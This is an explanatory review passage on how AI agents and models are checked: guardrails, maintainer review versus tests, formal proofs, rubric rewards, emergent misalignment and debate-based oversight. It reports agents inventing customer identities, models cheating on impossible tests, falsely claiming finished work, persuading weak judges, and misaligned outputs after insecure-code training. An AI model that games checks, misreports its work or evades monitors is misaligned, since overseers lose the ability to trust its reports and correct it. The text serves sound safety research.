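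The details of the experiment, reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), don't support blaming the guardrail. The experiment tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks. The guardrail was a model judge rather than a set of program rules, and the same model played both agent and judge. Even without a guardrail, the agents rarely completed a task without breaking a rule. They completed 5% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and domain, but only 0% to 2.6% safely. With a judge that knew the policy, they completed 0% to 4.7% safely.

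Blocking also did little to stop the agents from finishing their tasks. With a judge, they succeeded in 21.3% of runs that had no blocks or tool errors, and in 18.7% of runs that had blocks but no tool errors. The main drawback was extra computation, as the guarded agents processed 2 to 2.8 times as much text.

Even the 94% is hard to interpret. It refers to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the guarded agent completed 21.5% of tasks and a separate audit found a violation in nearly all of the completed ones. That result would be very unlikely if the judge had stopped 94% of the violations counted in the audit, so the judge and the audit probably counted different things.

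The most common violation was inventing an identity or an order number. In one unguarded run, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. Program rules should be good at preventing this kind of failure. Sah and colleagues propose a rule that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier tool result, but they did not test it.

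Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low. They give the same rating to seven of the nine main claims they assess, including the encouraging claim that rule-based guardrails achieve perfect compliance in restricted domains. Most of these claims rest on one or two studies in narrow settings. One person did the review's original screening, and a later check found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

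### Turning policies into rules

A symbolic guardrail enforces a rule as written, which may differ from the policy its writer had in mind. Dantas and colleagues consider translating the policy into a rule the main bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which models turn plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid code 96.1% of the time, but code with the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

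These figures are weak evidence about guardrails, because the descriptions were of planning problems, not safety rules, and GPT-4o is an old model. Kamath and colleagues report that more recent leading models can translate policies into Agent-C's rule language. But the gap between valid and correct code shows why translation errors are dangerous. A rule with the wrong meaning can run for months without an error message, while its owners believe they are protected.

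A runtime rule can easily miss a small part of the policy it enforces, as Agent-C's refund rule does. The shop's policy allows a refund to an existing gift card, but the rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so another part of the system has to check that the card exists.

Rules also go out of date. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoSpec* that developers keep changing an agent's model, tools and instructions, so rules that once worked well begin to raise false alarms or miss new hazards. Some hazards come from combinations of actions. Reading a password file and contacting an outside server may each be routine, but doing one after the other could be theft.

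The AutoSpec system revises existing rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the runs that the current rules get wrong, looks for conditions that distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones, and tests possible edits. For example, it might add an exception for temporary files to a ban on destructive file operations. On 291 runs of agents that execute code or control robots, AutoSpec reduced false alarms by up to 94% while still catching most unsafe runs. Experts can read and inspect the revised rules. The method assumes that the labels are right, which is more reasonable for a deleted system folder than for a reply that some people find offensive.

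### Contested and delayed harm

It is hard to build a guardrail against a contested harm because there is no agreed condition to test. An operator can still choose one. For example, a company could block every chatbot reply that mentions suicide, and a program could enforce that rule perfectly. But the chatbot would then refuse harmless questions too, which is itself a contested harm. The guardrail guarantees that replies follow the company's rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule prevents harm. Using a model as the judge doesn't settle the disagreement either.

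A guardrail can stop delayed harm if the cause appears in an action it can check. For example, if an agent tries to publish a password, the guardrail can detect and block that action, even if a thief might not have used the password for a year. A developer could also require a security scan before an agent releases new code, which would catch some of the flaws that attackers might exploit later.

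Growing dependence on a chatbot involves no such action to block. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the evidence came from what participants said about their feelings, which a monitor of the chatbot's replies would not detect. Two people could also have identical conversations and only one of them be harmed. A rule based only on the conversation would then have to block both or allow both.

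A developer could instead use a stricter rule, such as a daily limit on conversation time, which a program can enforce as easily as a spending cap. The limit might prevent some dependence, but it would also cut off people who benefit from longer conversations. To choose a sensible limit, the developer would need to study how users fare over months, which is the slow research that an automatic check is supposed to avoid.

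Some guardrails try to predict violations. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the review by Dantas and colleagues, learns from records of past runs, including violations, how likely an agent is to break a rule soon. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to about 16 seconds before a violation without false alarms. A similar method could in principle predict harms that take months to appear, but it would need records that include those harms, and few developers have records that connect conversations with users' later lives.

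### Agents with narrow jobs

Hong and colleagues respond to these limits by arguing that many useful agents have narrow jobs, so program rules may be enough to prevent their worst actions. An airline's agent, for example, may have access only to reservation tools, with no way to browse the internet or run code. Its developers can list most of the damage it could do and write a rule against each item, such as refunding a flight that has already flown, without needing a general theory of harm.

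This argument is strong when a single mistake could do serious harm. GPT-5 broke enforceable rules in at least 20% of the airline tasks, even though the rules were in its instructions. A better model would presumably break them less often, but a company that could lose its patient database may want a guarantee rather than fewer violations. The argument also provides an innocent explanation for some of the concentration in AI safety research. Researchers test symbolic guardrails on rule-bound tool use because those guardrails can't offer guarantees without precise rules.

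It is unclear how widely the reply applies, because Hong and colleagues ran their tests on benchmarks and have no data on how many deployed agents are narrow or how much of total harm comes from them. General-purpose agents such as Claude Code can edit files, run commands and use the internet, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

Narrow agents can also do harm with words alone. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. Invented information is one of the four problems their program rules can't catch. An airline can prevent false statements about refunds by showing fixed text when a customer asks about them, but it has to do this separately for every subject on which a false answer could be costly.

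## What do automatic checks miss in code and mathematics?

Even in code and mathematics, where automatic checks work best, passing the check is a proxy for doing the job. Tests and proofs, like guardrails, cover only what someone specified. Code that passes its tests may still be unfit for use, or may pass only because a model cheated. A correct proof may establish something other than what people wanted to know.

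### Would maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers of open-source software projects review each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it. They usually want more than a test suite can check, because they have to maintain the code afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared maintainers' standards with those of automatic tests.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. It passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none that a project could merge without more work. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One didn't do the main job correctly. METR estimated that a person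 would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken people.

Four patches are too few to estimate a rate. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from models.

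The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 points lower on average than their test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests counted as rejected after the adjustment.

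Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported bug. The rejection rate therefore overstates how much of the code was dangerous. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches had in 2025, so the standard was lower than usual.

Maintainers are an imperfect standard too, since they turned down about a third of the human changes their own projects had accepted. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after review. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the faults.

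The tests in this sample seldom rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 of the problems and found a valid patch for only one. OpenAI found far more tests that rejected correct solutions, but it had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing.

The newest model in METR's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that more recent models make developers substantially faster, whereas those of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. Some gap remained in June 2026, when Cognition, which sells a coding agent, published a benchmark based on the standards of more than 20 maintainers. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the top score on the hardest tasks was 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8. That score isn't comparable with METR's figures because it excludes the easier tasks.

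### Cheating on impossible tasks

Reward hacking is possible with tests as well as with model judges. Suppose a program is meant to identify leap years and is tested on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only stores those three answers would pass every test, but it couldn't handle any other year. More tests would make this harder, but no test suite can cover every possible input.

Researchers can't distinguish that program from an honest one by test results alone. To measure cheating, they set tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. A model has to cheat to pass these tests, so researchers can count how often it tries.

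Bowkis and colleagues cite two results of this kind as evidence that current models make serious errors in research work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Both figures need context.

The 45% comes from the system card for Opus 4.7, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results for five models, each tested with and without an instruction not to cheat.

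| Model | Cheating attempts by default | Cheating attempts when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

A simple instruction reduced Opus 4.7's cheating rate by almost three-quarters. Perhaps the model sometimes thought the user just wanted the tests to pass, and stopped when told otherwise. That doesn't explain the remaining 12.5%, where the model cheated despite a direct instruction not to.

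Small differences in the table probably mean nothing. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 40 attempts. If so, the true rate for the 45% result could be from about 30% to 60%.

Models also cheat outside coding. In *Reward Hacking*, hugobowne reports that on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time and Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time. When the models were told not to cheat, the rate fell to 3.8% for Mythos Preview but was higher for Opus 4.6, at 31.6%.

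The 29% for GPT-5.5 comes from a single programming task. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* attributes the result to Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, and gives 7% for the previous model, GPT-5.4. The increase is worrying, but one task can't show how often the model lies about its work in general.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on more ordinary work, as described in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It took real coding sessions by its staff, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 continue them from partway through, and used a monitoring model to rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. About 0.01% of each model's continuations reached level 3, and none reached level 4. A false claim to have finished might well count as minor on this scale, so the two results don't conflict. But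 rates on impossible tasks are a poor guide to how often models do serious harm in everyday work.

Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. This fault is broader than cheating on tests, but it suggests that the newer model was no better at keeping to the user's intentions.

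### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Formal proof avoids the leap-year problem because a proof can cover every possible input. To prove that a program is correct, someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. A model or a person then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker can verify that proof.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs suits language models especially well because it doesn't matter how unreliable the author of a proof is. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine thoroughly.

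A proof checker doesn't protect against errors in the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but the checker can't detect this omission because it has no information about what the author meant.

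In mathematics, people can often check the statement quickly even when the proof is enormous. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 2026, Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician can trust the result without reading them all, and mainly needs to confirm that the one-line final statement is Fermat's.

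Software specifications are usually longer, and they depend on a model of the machine that runs the program. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that people must still check the definitions, the model and the proof checker. An error in any of them could undermine the result. A bug report is much easier to trust than a proof, because it concerns one input that anyone can try, while a proof covers all inputs.

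Keles therefore considers the phrase "formally verified software" misleading and thinks people should name the specific properties proved instead. Even famous verified systems still had bugs after extensive expert review. AI has greatly increased the number of verified programs, so each is likely to get less scrutiny.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

A project by Anthropic and a company called Theorem shows the capabilities and limits of such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

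The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crash it. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Fuzzing can't rule out a crash because it can't try every input. Inputs can be up to 64 megabytes, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

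Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected results of fuzz tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. The Rocq proof checker verified the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

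The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so a program that uses a library differently could still crash. It assumes a fixed amount of memory and programs that do one thing at a time. It also relies on the team's models of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Not crashing is also only a small part of working correctly, since an image library could satisfy the theorem while returning a blank picture for every file.

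This last limit matters most when a model may change the code as well as write the proof. Claude patched some bugs, and if a patch prevented a crash by removing a useful feature, a valid proof would still be possible. Someone would have to read the patch or run other tests to notice the missing feature. Anthropic is publishing many of the materials, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications it couldn't prove, and has invited others to check the work.

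The team proved its theorems about the machine instructions that a processor runs, not the code that people write. This removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates that code into instructions and can have bugs. But a proof about a RISC-V program doesn't cover the same library compiled for x86, the type of processor in most personal computers. Proofs for x86 are harder because the processor is harder to model. In October 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what two security companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program of a common kind.

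### Which properties become checkable?

Proof used to take so much work that people reserved it for a few critical systems. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, where verifying 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years. Anthropic and Theorem needed a few weeks for their 123 libraries. The properties they proved are much simpler than seL4's, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable, but few people would have attempted the newer project by hand.

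Easily produced proofs are most useful where one specification fits many programs. Nearly all software should avoid crashing, and the fuzz tests already existed, so nobody had to write 123 descriptions of what the libraries are for. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a more general version, in which people write a generator once and it produces the specification for each new task. The human work then stays the same however many programs the model verifies.

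A property specific to one program needs its own specification, and writing it is now the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had a model formalise one of the company's software tools, which led to 16 bug fixes. Those bugs are real even if the formal description was incomplete, but showing that the tool is correct would be much harder, because the description would have to be right.

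Models can write specifications too, though it is harder to tell whether they are correct. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 study in which Claude's specifications for a set of programming problems were arguably valid in 98.8% of cases, while the benchmark accepted 81.3%. Where the two differ, someone has to judge how to interpret the problem, and this is usually harder for real software.

For some software, no specification would capture what people want. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but they have no formula for a good seat. Making proofs easier to produce therefore extends automatic checking mainly to properties that people can already state precisely. For example, a developer could prove that a chatbot's software never sends a message to the wrong user, but not that the message is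 kind.

### Visible failures

Researchers know about these failures largely because code is easy to check. METR could measure the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments because every patch either passed or failed the tests. Anthropic could measure the effect of one sentence of instruction because cheating on an impossible task is easy to recognise. A model that skims a long legal file and claims to have read it all may be just as dishonest, but such cases would be much harder to count. The many reports of cheating on code are therefore weak evidence that models cheat more there than elsewhere, but they are a good reason to study cheating on code first.

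The same failures are a warning about safety methods that researchers evaluate only with an automatic check. The original test scores would not have revealed any of these failures. METR needed maintainers to find the bad patches, and Anthropic had to design tasks that no honest solution could pass. If a company trains a model not to cheat and its cheating detector then finds fewer cases, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the detector misses.

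People can often tell the difference by reviewing a random sample of passing outputs. If maintainers reviewed 100 passing patches and rejected half, the true rejection rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to reveal a problem as large as the one METR found. This works for code because maintainers can usually recognise a bad patch when they read it.

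## Do methods built on checkable tasks work on tasks without a check?

Methods built on checkable tasks often work on tasks without a check, but with smaller gains, and much of the evidence is about how capable a model is, not how safe. To test transfer, researchers apply the same method in a different domain and compare the gains. They need a measure in the new domain that wasn't used to tune the method, because tuning can raise a score without improving the work. It also helps to know how much a method designed for the new domain would gain there, because a gain of 5 points is good transfer if the specialised method gains 6 but poor transfer if it gains 50.

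### Verifier training and conversation

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems and an automatic checker rewards the correct answers. Conversation has no answer key, so developers usually train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between replies to predict which replies people will like.

These two kinds of training normally differ in both their prompts and their rewards, which makes them hard to compare. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and rewards separately. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions (mostly on science and engineering) or ordinary chat requests. The verifier compared the final answer with a key, using a program for mathematics and a small model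 for the web questions. The reward model scored whole replies without access to a key.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
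| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two columns show the percentage of problems solved. The chat columns show roughly how often a model judge rated the replies above those of an older OpenAI model.

Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, 93% of the 8.2-point gain from verifier training, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. On harder competition problems, it produced 61% of the gain from verifier training. The result for code is less surprising, because 24% of the chat prompts were about technology and computing.

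Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the chat-trained model's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. More verifiable questions didn't seem to help. General-Reasoner, which another team trained on 230,000 of them, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the models trained on 5,000.

Even these figures may overstate how well verifier training transfers to chat. The starting model had not been trained as an assistant, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies ran on until they hit the length limit. After verifier training, only 3% did, so some of the gain in chat may come from learning to finish an answer. When Yin and colleagues started from a Llama model that could already follow instructions, verifier training on mathematics added only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard,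 while chat training added 14.3 and 19.9. Verifier training also added only 3.2 points in mathematics for that model, so there was less improvement to transfer.

The chat scores depend on a model judge, which may share the reward model's biases. The ranking didn't change after adjusting for length and formatting, or when a second judge was used. But the chat-trained model's lead over the two verifier-trained models on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13 under the second judge. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the lead.

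Training in mathematics barely needed a verifier, which is the most interesting result for the wider question. Yin and colleagues did need an answer key to discover this. A check can therefore matter much more for measuring a method than for making it work. Their study covers single replies, not long tasks with tools. They measured ability and appeal but did not test whether the trained models were safer.

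### Rubrics and reference answers

Developers can also try to make open-ended work checkable, for example by writing a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the danger signs, 3 for advice on fluids and 2 for suggesting when to call a doctor. A model judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is the share of points earned. A reply that covers only the danger signs and fluids gets 0.8.

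Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a much stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then regraded the replies with the same rubrics. The team counted how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had only just begun to credit.

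With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit to a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion, treated an implied statement as explicit, or accepted a related point as the required one.

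A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, leading models using the rubric preferred its replies to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same leading models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

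The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on things a reply should contain and under 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people judge the final replies, and they trained each version only once. Still, their outside judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

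Reward hacking takes different forms under mechanical verifiers and rubrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the open rule-gaming found under verifiers with the flattery, self-praise and padding found under rubrics. A method for catching rule-gaming may therefore miss the hacks found under rubrics. To counter hacking under rubrics, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template.

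A second way to extend checking starts from good example answers. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model pick out key points and keywords from up to three reference answers per prompt. The model also wrote short programs to check features such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary software ran these programs on each new reply and measured how closely its keywords, including their order, matched those in a reference.

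This worked well on general instruction-following. A small Qwen model's average over five open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 31.1, compared with 28.8 when it was trained with a reward model and 28.3 with a rubric judge. Training it to imitate ten times as many example answers gave 30.5. The checks added less than 1% to the computation.

These results complicate Yin and colleagues' conclusion that gains on open-ended work require a reward model. Their verifiers checked only the final answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues used programs to check many features of the whole reply. The limit therefore seems to come from checking only the final answer rather than from using a program. But these programs test how closely a reply resembles a reference, so they inherit the reference's faults. They can also miss a reversal of meaning, since a reply that recommends taking two medicines together could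 contain the same keywords, in the same order, as a reference that warns against it.

### Bad behaviour that spreads from code

Harmful behaviour can also transfer. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to respond with insecure code to prompts that hadn't asked for security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on similar insecure code when the prompts gave an educational reason for it. The effect therefore seems to have depended on whether the prompts asked for the flaws, not on the code alone.

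The effect is real but less common than first reported. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions selected because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, training each twice. Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one.

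When the effect did appear, it could be stark. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 were asked to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. The version trained on secure code answered "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and killing them.

Both consistently affected models were very large, and the effect grew with size across all the models. An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters found a weak trend in the opposite direction. The measured effect also depends on how outputs are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when researchers rescored the same outputs with a different judge or threshold.

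Training on other kinds of bad data can cause more broad misbehaviour than training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which insecure code produced no broad misbehaviour in one model, Qwen3-32B, while bad medical data produced it in about 42% of answers. Researchers who tested that model only with insecure code would have missed the problem. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The kind of misbehaviour also varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that insecure code tends to lead to attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while incorrect advice tends to lead to directly harmful recommendations.

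Learning to cheat on tasks can have a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which models trained on harmless examples of reward hacking misbehaved more widely, though the effect was weak or absent in two of the models tested. This is another reason for safety researchers to study cheating on code, since a model that learns to cheat there may become less trustworthy elsewhere.

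Early stopping is one of the few safety methods tested both on code and on other data. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it began to misbehave more widely. Stopping training early avoided the wider misbehaviour in five of seven cases (71%) while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. When they trained models on medical data instead, early stopping kept the misbehaviour from spreading to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. The method worked about as often outside code, though the numbers are small.

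However, early stopping doesn't always remove the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that early stopping only suppressed the behaviour in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. It also describes three other remedies that made misbehaviour rarer, though it could still reappear in certain contexts, some of them harmless. A developer who tested only the original prompts could wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour was gone.

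### Debate and other forms of oversight

Scalable oversight is meant for tasks that people can't check unaided, so its value depends almost entirely on whether results from checkable tasks carry over to those tasks. Debate is the scalable oversight method with the longest experimental record. Its early results, from 2022 to 2024, depended on the set-up. Short debates about reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. Debate did help when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, because they could quote evidence from it. When the debaters had no extra text, judges often did about as well by answering the question directly.

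More recent work tests debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read only the solution. The model soon learned to persuade the judge, so rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The critic earned whatever reward the solver lost.

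Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak after the two-point gain instead of declining. This matters more than the gain itself because developers can't see the peak on a task without an answer key, so they can't stop there.

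Kenton and colleagues want to use debate for work such as open-ended research and difficult value judgements. They sensibly tested it first on mathematics, where they could measure accuracy against the true answers while keeping those answers out of debate training. In early trials, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. An answer key lets researchers confirm that such a critic is defeating correct solutions, but on a disputed question, a critic that always wins might be right.

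*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate outside mathematics. Human judges chose between two claims about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single model that argued for one answer did not help.

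This is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%, so the judges still made many mistakes. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related claims the debate had not covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But their own test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the data gave no statistical evidence of a real change.

Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. A method that helps people may therefore fail in a fully automated system. Stronger systems may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

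In weak-to-strong training, an idea from 2023, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. This training can come close to its ceiling without transferring well, as Wen and colleagues found when they tried one of their agents' best ideas on a much larger model.

An approach that needs fewer resources is to compute how improbable each word of the first model's answer is under a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this on three kinds of question. Their score is the chance that a random wrong answer looks more improbable under the second model than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

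| Task | Model and checker | Best score from the model's own uncertainty | Best score from the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | OLMo-7B, checked by Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Trivia, with a source text | Llama-3-8B, checked by Qwen-7B | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama-1B, checked by Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The second model helped most where the first was confidently wrong. It added nothing on the trivia questions, where the first model's uncertainty was already a good indicator of its errors. In mathematics, the improvement was modest even though the second model could solve 90% of the problems itself. The method was not especially suited to tasks that a program can easily grade. These models are small and fairly old, and two models that share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer.

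People can sometimes check part of a question that none of them can answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements. For each question, they pick one of *K* possible answers at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is right. Among the questions where the specialist rules an answer out, let *q* be the share on which the model avoided that answer. Then:

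accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the option a specialist rejected on 90% of four-choice questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. In this case, the estimate needs about 3.9 times as many labels to be as precise as one based on known answers. The method worked on medical and financial benchmarks, so oversight research can extend beyond code and mathematics. But the method still needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer, and specialists who don't rule out that answer.

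### Errors that nobody notices

All these experiments had known answers or some other standard to compare against. Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens without such a standard in work that AI companies hope to automate. Under the plan they examine, AI agents would do much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. If that generation appeared safe, it would assess the one after it.

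Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they don't pursue a hidden goal. They argue that the plan could still fail in two ways. An individual study might contain a mistake that reviewers can't recognise. Or every study might be sound within its stated uncertainty, but the overall assessment might combine them badly.

If ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If all ten instead rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%.

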